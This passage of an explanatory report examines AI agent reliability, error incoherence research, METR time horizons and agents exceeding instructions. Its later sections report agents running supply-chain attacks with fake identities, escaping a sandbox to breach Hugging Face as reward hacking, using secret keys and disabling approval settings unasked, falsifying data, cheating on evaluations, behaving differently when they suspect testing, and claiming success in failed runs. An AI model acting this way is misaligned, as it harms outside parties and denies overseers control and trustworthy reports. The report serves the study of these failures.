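Stronger models lost a larger share of their successes than weaker models did to two hazards, requests from other people and requests involving other apps, but a smaller share to unclear errors. One reason for the larger losses is that stronger models were more likely to read the messages that contained the hazards. When agents read a request from someone other than the user, they followed it in 46% of runs. In most scenarios, however, the researchers had added an instruction to read the user's texts or emails, which an agent might reasonably take as a hint that the messages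 mattered.

Thirteen of the models attempted every task four times. To measure consistency, the researchers compared the share of tasks that a model solved every time with the share it solved at least once. The gap grew from 9 percentage points on normal tasks to 27 with all the hazards for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it shrank for the weakest models. Lia and Dipta conclude that hazards make the strongest models less consistent.

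Much of this pattern follows from the success rates alone. If every task had the same chance of success p, and the four attempts were independent, the gap would be

gap = 1 − (1 − p)⁴ − p⁴

The gap is widest at p = 0.5 and disappears at 0 and 1. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from near the top of the range to the lower middle, where mixed results are more likely, while the weakest models' rates fell from near the middle toward zero, where they are less likely. At Sol's two success rates, the formula gives gaps of 27 and 75 points. The researchers measured gaps of 9 and 27 points, about a third as large in both cases. By this rough standard, Sol was no more erratic with the hazards than expected from its lower success rate.

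Most of the loss in performance was repeatable. With the hazards present, Sol solved only 44% of the tasks even when its best result in four attempts was counted, compared with 93% in a single attempt at the normal tasks. For all 13 models, tasks they could no longer solve at all accounted for more of the loss than tasks they solved only sometimes. Testers who know about these hazards can find many such failures in advance, but will miss them if they test only without the hazards. The agents also gave little warning, claiming success in 88% of failed runs when all the hazards were present.

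GPT-6 Astra does not fit a simple link between capability and fragility. It came fifth on the normal tasks and first with the hazards, though the researchers ran it only once per task. The losses also depend on how the researchers built the hazards. Agents lost 3.6% of their successes when the researchers planted instructions in an email, but 24.3% when they planted them in a text message.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

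GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost identical answers every time it chose between 20 tokens and a sure amount, but its successes fell by two thirds when other people's messages interfered with its work. These results are compatible because the first measures whether a model repeats a choice, and the second measures whether it still reaches the right result when its surroundings change. Models' ability to predict when they are likely to fail is separate from both, and it has barely improved on GAIA.

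Easy tests can also hide differences between models. Once a model calculates the value of a simple gamble correctly every time, it can't become more consistent on that task. Most models in the Princeton study already scored close to the maximum for coping with failed tools, so that test could hardly show whether greater capability helps.

On a fixed task, greater capability eventually makes success more consistent, although consistency may fall first. But people don't keep giving agents the same tasks. Suppose a company always gives its agent work that the agent completes about 91% of the time. Each new agent almost never fails at the old tasks, so the company moves it on to harder ones. By the chess formula, outcome consistency on the company's current work stays at 0.67 with each new agent, but the failures now happen on harder tasks.

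## Whether errors become more random on longer and harder tasks

Companies give improved agents harder work, so they need to know whether the agents' mistakes on it are mostly repeated or random. Testers can find a fault that recurs in every run, but they may miss one that appears in a tenth of runs. The answer is also relevant to Sutskever's claim that AI becomes less predictable the more it reasons.

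### Splitting error into bias and variance

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and three models each answer it four times:

| Answers | Average | Squared bias | Variance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 8, 12, 8, 12 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 11, 13, 11, 13 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Squared bias is the squared distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance between its answers and their own average. Together they make up the average squared error:

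E[(f − y)²] = (E[f] − y)² + E[(f − E[f])²]

Here f is the model's answer, y is the right answer, and E stands for the average over repeated runs. *Error incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error incoherence = variance / (squared bias + variance)

It is 0% for the first model, 100% for the second and 20% for the third. The first two have the same error, but averaging the second model's answers would give 10.

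### The survey behind the idea

In 2023 the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein questioned an assumption he saw behind many fears of superintelligence, that a much smarter AI would pursue a goal much more single-mindedly than people do. He suspected that smarter agents behave less coherently, and called this the hot mess theory of intelligence. He argued that people are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet and constantly sabotage themselves.

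Fourteen scientists with a background in neuroscience or machine learning took part in a survey. Some of them listed 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five ranked these by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning roughly how well a single fixed goal explains what the entity does. The participants weren't told the hypothesis. Among living creatures, organizations and AI models, the entities that one group considered smarter were those that the other considered less coherent.

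The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may not have been judging the same thing. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot. He also suggested that people may mistake a plan they can't follow for a lack of one, since they understand fewer of a crow's actions than a sea anemone's. Critics added that simple things are easy to describe with one goal. For example, a ball rolling downhill can look perfectly coherent because it always lowers its potential energy.

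He also conceded that a smarter entity might be less coherent yet better at getting what it wants, if its abilities grow faster than its coherence shrinks. The survey is therefore weak evidence about how AI systems behave. Its lasting contribution was a footnote in which he restated the theory in terms researchers could measure, as a claim that the errors of very capable AI will come mostly from variance rather than bias.

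### Longer reasoning

Three years later, a team that included Sohl-Dickstein did so in *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026). They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), software repairs (SWE-bench Verified), and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would feel about being disconnected.

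Statisticians usually estimate variance by training a model repeatedly. Hägele and colleagues instead ran every question at least 30 times on each model without retraining it. On the science questions, they let the leading models give a probability for each option, so uncertainty could appear in those probabilities instead of as different choices across runs.

They then sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, or by how many actions it took. Error incoherence rose with length for every model and type of task, but at different rates. On the software repairs, o3-mini started with the lowest incoherence but rose fastest, while o4-mini started higher and rose more slowly. The team picked an extreme case as an illustration, in which Sonnet 4 switched between two answers about being disconnected in almost every run.

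Models reason longer about harder questions, so this result alone can't separate length from difficulty. Hägele and colleagues therefore split the runs on each question at the median length and compared the two halves. The longer half had much higher error incoherence, although accuracy was nearly the same in both halves.

When the researchers instead gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved, and error incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Reasoning itself therefore doesn't seem to make errors more random. A run that is unusually long for its question may result from confusion rather than cause it. But accuracy hardly differed between long and short runs, so a user couldn't reliably tell from a run's length whether the answer was wrong.

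These results only partly fit Sutskever's claim. Asking the models for extra reasoning made them more accurate and, if anything, made their errors a little less random.

### Larger models

Model size had a mixed effect on error incoherence. Hägele and colleagues gave MMLU questions to Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion weights and grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their errors also became less incoherent on the easiest questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed the same or rose, although the team calls this trend noisy.

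Squared bias fell with model size at about the same rate in every group. Variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions than on the easy ones, so it made up a growing share of the remaining errors on the hard questions. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models didn't on MMLU. Across the Qwen3 models, reasoning length predicted error incoherence better than model size did.

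The team found a clearer effect of size in an artificial task. They trained small networks, from 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. The height of the surface at a point x is

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

where b is the lowest point and A is a grid of numbers that sets the shape of the bowl. They chose a shape that curves 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another, which makes the descent harder. After training on 20,000 descents, each network made its own descents from 4,096 starting points, taking 2,048 steps from each and beginning every step where its last one had ended.

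A network has a bias if its final positions center on the wrong point, and variance if they scatter around the right one. Bias fell much faster than variance as the networks got larger, so the larger networks' remaining errors were more incoherent. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably.

That conclusion is encouraging for anyone who fears that capable AI will pursue a wrong goal, but the experiment supports it only weakly. Critics pointed out that a small network's bias came from its inability to reach the goal, not from pursuing a different one. The networks also ran at temperature zero, so the experiment measured variance across different starting points rather than across repeated attempts at the same task. Every example in the training data moved toward the correct goal, which developers can't guarantee when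 they train on a proxy goal.

### What the word "incoherence" hides

A model can become more "incoherent" while varying less. Compare an older model A with a newer model B, using invented numbers:

| Model | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 25% |
| B | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 80% |

B's error is a quarter of A's, and its variance is slightly lower. Its error incoherence is still more than three times as high because it has almost no bias. Critics objected that calling capable models more incoherent will lead readers to think they behave more erratically, which needn't be true. They also noted that a broken program that gives the same wrong answer to every question has an error incoherence of zero.

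The software repairs make the problem especially plain, because automatic tests score them as pass or fail. If a model passes a test in a share p of its runs, its squared bias on that test is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). These add up to 1 − p, so

error incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

On a single test, error incoherence equals the success rate. If a model's pass rate rises from 50% to 90%, its error incoherence also rises from 50% to 90%. By the Princeton researchers' formula, its outcome consistency rises too, from 0 to 0.64.

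The formula also counts any rare failure as mostly random. If a model deletes a user's files in 1% of runs, 99% of that error is variance, even if the model does so for the same reason every time. A model with high error incoherence could therefore still sometimes pursue a goal of its own.

### The dispute over task difficulty

When error incoherence rises on longer repairs, more of the failures are on tests that the model sometimes passes. Some critics thought this result was trivial. They argued that harder tasks cause more mistakes and that there is no reason to expect systematic misbehavior to increase as well, so the random share has to go up. But a model fails every time at a task that is far too hard for it, which counts as bias and lowers error incoherence.

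A better objection is that, for many questions, a short argument can make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long one can lead to almost any answer. Longer runs would then end in more varied answers whichever model produced them. Comparing long and short runs on the same question controls for the question's difficulty, but not for this effect. Hägele and colleagues say they didn't investigate what causes the link between longer runs and more varied answers.

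Sohl-Dickstein told critics online that the link between length and error incoherence was extremely robust, and that greater intelligence didn't consistently make errors less incoherent. He added that the team was measuring the makeup of errors, and that AI companies work hard to reduce total error but not to change its makeup. He argued that a model secretly pursuing its own goal would show up as bias, because it would keep producing the same unwanted result. That is true only if the model acts on the goal during the test. If it behaves well whenever someone is measuring, the goal adds nothing to the measured error.

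He also accepted some of the criticism, saying that the team had written its blog post too hastily and apologizing for the sloppy parts. A co-author agreed that "coherence" had confused readers and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. In the abstract that the ICLR conference lists for *The Hot Mess of AI*, the team wrote that models become more incoherent the longer they reason. It revised the abstract to say that "their failures" become more incoherent.

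In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relation between intelligence and error incoherence "inconsistent." They present the results as one piece of evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal that developers didn't train for. But they say models may still coherently pursue badly chosen goals that developers did train for.

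The tasks in these experiments had known right answers, so there was little difference between what the researchers wanted and what they scored. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts, one from the model missing its training objective and one from the objective being wrong. They worry that the second part will dominate as greater capability shrinks the first part and the variance. If so, the errors of a very capable model with a flawed proxy goal would be almost entirely systematic.

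The correlation between longer runs and more random errors holds despite the criticism, at least for the models of mid-2025. Errors are more random in larger models only for some models and some hard tasks. Neither finding means that a more capable model varies more on the same task. According to the blog post, both bias and variance fall as models grow.

### Averaging several answers

Random errors are easier to remove than repeated ones. Averaging E independent answers from the same model divides the variance by E but leaves the bias unchanged. Averaging four answers would cut model B's error by 60%, from 0.05 to 0.02, but model A's by only about 20%, from 0.20 to about 0.16.

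Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with o4-mini. They collected 320 answers to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size, as the theory predicts, and error incoherence fell too.

Like retrying, averaging doesn't help once an agent has done something irreversible, such as sending an email. A company could have several agents draft the email and let a person or another model choose one, but it would have to do this before every irreversible action.

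### How small errors add up

If an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Because errors compound from step to step, cutting the error rate per step to a tenth lets an agent handle tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step would barely show on a test of single steps, but it raises success on 100-step tasks from 37% to 90%.

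The formula assumes that every step is equally risky, that mistakes are independent, and that the agent never recovers from one. Real agents break all three assumptions:

- An agent may notice its mistakes and repair them. If it makes a mistake in 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps go wrong for good, and it completes 100 steps 90% of the time.
- Mistakes may come in clusters, for instance because the agent misread the instructions at the start. With the same average of 1%, more runs then contain no mistakes at all. In the extreme case, one run in 100 is wrong at every step and the other 99 are perfect.
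- Later steps may be harder because the agent has more files and messages to keep track of. If its success rate is 99% for the first 50 steps and 98% for the next 50, it completes only 22% of runs.

The evidence on whether models correct themselves while reasoning is thin. Hägele and colleagues counted how often Qwen3 models wrote "Wait," which often marks a second thought. On GPQA, the count had no clear relation to error incoherence. On MMLU, models that wrote it more often had higher error incoherence, perhaps because they reconsidered too much. The team suspects that larger reasoning budgets help by giving models room to backtrack, but it didn't show this.

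Compounding explains why long tasks fail more often, but not why the failures become more random. Hägele and colleagues observe that variance builds up over a run unless something corrects it. Bias builds up too, and it can do so faster. Suppose a ship drifts off course by a fixed amount b each hour and also by a random amount with variance s². After n hours, the squared bias is n²b² and the variance is ns². With b = 0.01 and s = 0.1, variance makes up 99% of the squared error after one hour, 50% after 100 hours and 9% after 1,000. If the models' errors piled up in this way, they would become more systematic on longer runs. They became more random instead, so the models' mistakes probably didn't keep pushing in one direction.

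### The gap between 50% and 80% success

METR's time horizons show how much task length costs in reliability, because METR estimates them for an 80% success rate as well as for 50%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve behind both figures, which is equivalent to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β).

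On the same set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. A company that can accept failure half the time could therefore give the model tasks about ten times as long as a company that needs it to succeed 80% of the time could.

If an agent had the same small chance of failing in every minute of work, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time would be about 3.1 times the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time (log 0.5 / log 0.8). METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found a ratio of roughly 5. One likely reason is that tasks of equal length aren't equally hard for a model. It fails at some short tasks and succeeds at some very long ones, so its success rate falls more gradually as tasks get longer.

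METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. By the pass-or-fail formula, variance can account for at most about 17% of its error on these tasks, whatever its success rates on the mixed third. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task, variance would account for 50% of its error.

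Most of GPT-5's failures on these tasks were therefore repeatable, which should make them easier to predict. This is consistent with the finding that errors become more random as runs get longer, because the random share of errors can grow and still be small.

If the 50% horizon grew faster than the 80% horizon, models would be managing longer tasks without becoming more reliable. That seemed to be happening at the end of 2025. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists 50% horizons on METR's older set of tasks of 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Both models had 80% horizons of around half an hour, so the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon rose from about 6 to about 10.

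Part of that gap came from the statistics. METR later corrected a mistake that had raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered 80% horizons generally. Even after the correction, the ratio for Opus 4.6 depends heavily on how METR fits the data:

| Method | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard curve | 12 hours | 1.2 hours | 10 |
| Adjusted for errors in the estimated task lengths | 7.6 hours | 1.3 hours | 6 |
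| Same steepness β for every model | 8.4 hours | 1.6 hours | 5 |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours | just over 2 hours | about 4 |

The last row is unrealistic because Opus 4.6 did fail some of those short tasks. METR included it to show how a few failures on easy tasks can flatten the whole curve. The third row deserves the most weight because its method best predicted results on tasks METR had left out of the fit. That method also gives every model the same ratio by design, so METR's data offer little support for the idea that reliability is falling behind.

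METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because that would require many more very short tasks and would depend too much on the method. Extending the standard curve to 99% for Opus 4.6 gives about 20 seconds, but that figure reflects the shape of the curve more than anything METR observed. So companies that need 99% success have no reliable measure of how long a task they can assign.

METR reports very similar growth in the 50% and 80% horizons, and estimates a doubling time of 131 days since 2023. If both keep doubling at that rate and the 50% horizon stays five times as long as the 80% horizon, models will reach 80% success in about 10 months on tasks they now complete half the time. If the 50% horizon is instead ten times as long, it would take about 14 months.

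## Whether more capable agents exceed their instructions more often

An agent that works alone for hours has many chances to do something nobody asked for. For example, it may finish its task but read files that its user meant to keep private along the way. The first camp expects this to happen more as agents get better at finding ways around obstacles, while the second expects developers to train agents not to do this, or operators to block it.

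In 2026 a government institute found that OpenAI's newest model exceeded its instructions far more often than its predecessors, while OpenAI found that the same model did so far less often. Both results bear on how well people can predict agents' failures and whether the limits people set for agents hold.

### Simulated attacks that nobody requested

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes the test. The agent had to solve a difficult hacking exercise at which earlier attempts had failed, and it appeared to have internet access that someone had left on by accident. In fact, other language models made up the result of every command, so the agent could not reach any real system.

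AISI tested whether the agent would attack outside targets to get its answer. It looked for supply chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra carried out a complete attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while GPT-5.5 never did. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. AISI ran the test without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity.

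The system card gives a lower figure for Astra, 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. The two figures may come from different versions of the test. If the tests are comparable, even 12% is about twice Sol's rate.

Astra mostly overstepped where its instructions left room for it, and only a few of these attacks fit the description "despite being told not to." In the 499 runs, the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in or out of bounds. When AISI ruled it out more explicitly, Astra attacked in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%), a reduction of about 97%.

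In a sample of runs that were likely to lead to overstepping, Astra's written reasoning always addressed what was in scope, but it often went ahead anyway. It also often requested the user's permission, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automatic reply to use its best judgment, and sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that no person had written it. Requests for permission can still warn an operator if someone is there to read them.

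The 29.2% counts completed attacks, so it reflects both willingness and skill. Suppose two models each attempt an attack in 30% of runs. If one completes a fifth of its attempts and the other nearly all, they will score about 6% and 29%, although they are equally willing. AISI says Astra carried out a range of attack activities more often than the older models, so skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference, but we can't tell from the completion rates how much it explains. Those rates also depend on how easy the simulated reviewers are to fool.

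AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation. Astra often suspected that its surroundings were simulated, and it might have behaved differently if it had believed they were real.

### Nineteen actions on the live internet

AISI based the simulation on real attacks, and it had recently seen an attempted one in its own tests. In late July 2026 it ran seven models on two simulated computer networks, 122 runs in all, as AISI's *Incident Report* describes. It gave the agents real internet access so that they could download tools, and it again switched off the cyber classifiers. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet:

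| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm, but it says that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, because people were vigilant.

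The 21% estimate is shaky. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, which also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise. Later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind, so the runs weren't independent, and one agent's conduct may have raised the count for several others.

The actions began on July 25. On July 28 AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic and ended every run within an hour. AISI kept control in the sense that people could stop the agents at any time, but the actions went unnoticed for three days because it had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened.

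### The Hugging Face breach and other cases

OpenAI had a more serious incident earlier that month, the breakout described above. The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym inside a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs safely. They got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open-source models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from one weekend. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing which model was responsible, and on July 21 OpenAI said its own models were responsible.

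OpenAI attributes the breach mainly to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

The agents were trying to score better on their test. According to Fortune (2026), they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report said the agent "wasn't trying to break things." METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Either way, the breach was a very large case of reward hacking.

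OpenAI also had earlier warnings. The contents list of its technical report has entries for May, when agents used a shared internal system in unexpected ways to communicate with one another, and early July, when agents compromised that system and caused an outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs. After the breach, OpenAI tightened the isolation of its most capable models, began monitoring all their tool use, and paused work that didn't meet the new rules.

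More cases came to light over the next two months:

- Claude models gained unauthorized access to three organizations during security tests. Anthropic says that it had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet.
- The CyberScoop reporter Derek B. Johnson quotes a statement that the security company Irregular had reported related incidents at other AI companies, all from the same testing environment.
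- On August 4 AISI and a second independent tester both disclosed attempts by OpenAI and Anthropic models to compromise outside systems, some of them successful, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).
- In September the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened files that weren't public.

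Companies started searching their records after July, so a run of disclosures like this one doesn't establish a rising rate. In Anthropic's search, a first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access. A second scan of those found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar severity. The rate was therefore less than one in two million transcripts. But nearly all of the incidents came from hacking tests with safeguards off, so the rate under those conditions must be far higher.

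### Newer models that overstep less

OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of tests designed to tempt a model into breaking a restriction. The system card reports these results:

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for a way around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions from a message board | 52% | 0% |
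| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Tried to get around a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |

The test with the planted target imitates the situation that led to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI chose the hardest ExploitGym problems and placed a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that the agent had no legitimate reason to attack. An agent stuck on the real problem could get the answer much more easily from there. Astra never tried to attack that system, although it solved only 1.3% of the problems legitimately. Being better at the assigned work therefore can't explain why it didn't take the shortcut.

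OpenAI says it didn't build training exercises to match this test, but it does penalize cheating and unauthorized actions in training generally. The result therefore suggests that those penalties also affected Astra's behavior in a situation it hadn't encountered in training.

Tests built to provoke misconduct can't show how common it is in ordinary work. To measure that, OpenAI had both Sol and Astra continue, in a simulation, 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. A monitoring program gave a serious flag to any action that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, so the count is a fairly direct measure of unpleasant surprises. Sol received 73 serious flags (0.135% of tasks) and Astra 34 (0.063%). Minor flags fell proportionally less, from 19.5% of tasks with Sol to 13.6% with Astra.

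Astra did get more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and secret keys. In one case, a user asked it to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications, and Astra found the service's secret key and used it to read messages without asking. In another, it set up an automated helper with broader permissions than the job required and turned off the setting that required approval for each action. Developers who limit what an agent may do also have to prevent it from giving its helpers more permissions than the job needs.

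The outside evaluator Apollo Research found an even larger improvement. In a simulated research task, Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. But Apollo warned against drawing strong conclusions from Astra's low rates, because Apollo had little time for the tests and Astra often remarked in its reasoning that someone was testing it. OpenAI found the same tendency in the coding simulation, but when it excluded every task on which either model had made such a remark, Astra still received 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

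AISI's own measurements also show no clear trend in cheating, in either direction, as models become more capable. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI counted how often models broke the rules of its hacking exercises or went outside their scope. Every model did so sometimes. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and the later GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI concluded that the details of a model's training matter a great deal. Its count is a minimum, because its detection program may have missed some cases.

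Later models don't always improve, however. OpenAI suspended the launch of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over this kind of behavior, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* ("GPT-6 Astra can carry out supply chain attacks"). Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. The second camp can point out that OpenAI noticed the problem and held the model back, and the first that the problem appeared in a newer model a few weeks after OpenAI reported its best results yet.

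### Why the same model did better and worse

In AISI's simulation, Astra attacked outside targets more often than Sol. In another test, Sol attacked a planted target more than half the time, while Astra never did. Both tests used hard hacking problems with safeguards turned off.

One possible explanation is that Astra respects boundaries it can see. Most of OpenAI's tests confront the agent with a refusal, a warning or an access block, whereas AISI's simulation left access open and gave no instructions about it. The drop from 12% to 0.4% after AISI clarified the scope fits this explanation. The result for the planted target doesn't, because no explicit rule protected that target either.

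Astra may instead have learned to avoid particular kinds of misconduct. Attacking the computers that run a test is an old form of cheating, so developers have had many examples to penalize. Deceiving strangers into accepting malicious code was new in 2026. If this explanation is right, training removes the failures that developers know about, and capable models find others. AISI acknowledges that testers face the same problem. It could build its simulation only because an earlier model had already behaved this way, and it calls spotting failures that no model has yet shown "an urgent and open technical question."

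Neither explanation has been tested directly. For now, a company can't take a favorable average for one kind of boundary as evidence that an agent will respect another kind.

### Rate, volume and severity

As with the insurer that gave its better agent far more claims, a lower rate of violations can go with more violations overall, and the harm also depends on how serious each one is. If N is the number of runs, r the chance of a violation in each run, and s the average damage per violation, then the expected harm is

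H = N × r × s

Suppose that a company replaces its agent with a better one (all the numbers are invented). The new agent oversteps a tenth as often, so the company uses it a hundred times as much and gives it access to more valuable systems:

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per month | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance of a violation per run | 1% | 0.1% |
| Violations per month | 100 | 1,000 |
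| Average damage per violation | $100 | $500 |
| Damage per run | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| Damage per month | $10,000 | $500,000 |

Violations per run fall tenfold and runs rise a hundredfold, so total violations rise tenfold. The expected damage per run halves, which makes a customer who orders one run safer than before, but the company's total damage rises 50-fold. This may still be worthwhile if each run is worth several dollars, at least when the people harmed are also the ones who benefit.

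In OpenAI's coding simulation, serious flags fell from 73 with Sol to 34 with Astra. But if employees gave Astra more than about 2.1 times as many tasks as they had given Sol, the total number of serious flags would be higher than before.

Rare disasters are also easy to miss in averages. If an agent has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster on each run, the chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 runs is about 1%. If its successor is ten times safer per run but is run a million times, the chance rises to about 9.5%.

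An agent's violations can become more severe even if its habits and workload stay the same. AISI warns that the consequences of cheating could grow even if models cheat at the same rate, because more capable models may find methods that do more damage and are harder to detect. A weak model that tries to break into a neighboring system usually fails, and its operator may never learn that it tried. OpenAI now treats unauthorized action by the model itself as a possible route to severe cyber harm, alongside misuse by criminals, and says a model with Astra's skills needs safeguards against both.

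### Capability, permissions and longer tasks

When researchers give several models the same tools and instructions, differences in permissions can't explain the results. Such comparisons have had conflicting results. The rate at which models exceeded their instructions rose steeply with capability in AISI's simulation, fell steeply in OpenAI's tests, and showed no trend in AISI's study of cheating. The Princeton researchers' customer-service tests support OpenAI's result, since the most capable model from each company broke the fewest rules.

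None of these comparisons isolates capability, because developers change a model's training at the same time as they make it more capable. Models from a single generation come closer. OpenAI's office-work test included two siblings of GPT-5.6 Sol, called Luna and Terra. The table ranks the three by their scores on a test of medical skill:

| Model | Medical score | Unintended outcomes | With confirmation policy |
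|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7 | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57.7 | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | 18.8% | 8.0% |

The rate of unintended outcomes doesn't rise or fall steadily with the score. It depends much more on the confirmation policy, the instructions on when the agent should stop and ask for approval. The policy cut every model's rate by more than half, while switching models changed it by about six points at most. Three models with fairly similar scores aren't enough to settle whether capability alone makes agents overstep, but there is no sign here that it does.

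Greater capability can still make a harmless permission dangerous. For years, AISI had given agents open internet access, which they used to fetch tools, and it had judged the risk acceptable. It now says that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced." Newer agents could use the same access to create identities and carry on a deception for days. People who upgrade an agent's model but leave its permissions unchanged may therefore be giving it more power without deciding to.

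Longer tasks also raise the rate per run because small chances of overstepping add up over many actions. Suppose each action carries an independent chance of overstepping. An old agent with a 0.1% chance per action and tasks of 20 actions would overstep in about 2% of its runs. A new agent with a 0.02% chance per action and tasks of 500 actions would overstep in about 9.5% of its runs. A report that listed only the rates per run would make the new agent look almost five times worse, even though it oversteps a fifth as often per action. Testers could avoid this by also publishing rates per action or per hour.

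Greater capability can also shorten tasks. In December 2026, AISI reported that two models had broken into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours. The newer model therefore had much less time to exceed its instructions on the same task. Both models were told to break in, so these results don't measure how often GPT-6.2 Astra would do so unasked.

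### Whether anyone could have foreseen the incidents

The programmer Simon Willison found AISI's incident "entirely unsurprising," since AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the classifiers. On this view, the incidents show little more than careless testing. Configuration mistakes did contribute to most of them. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the exercise as impossible to solve without going out of bounds.

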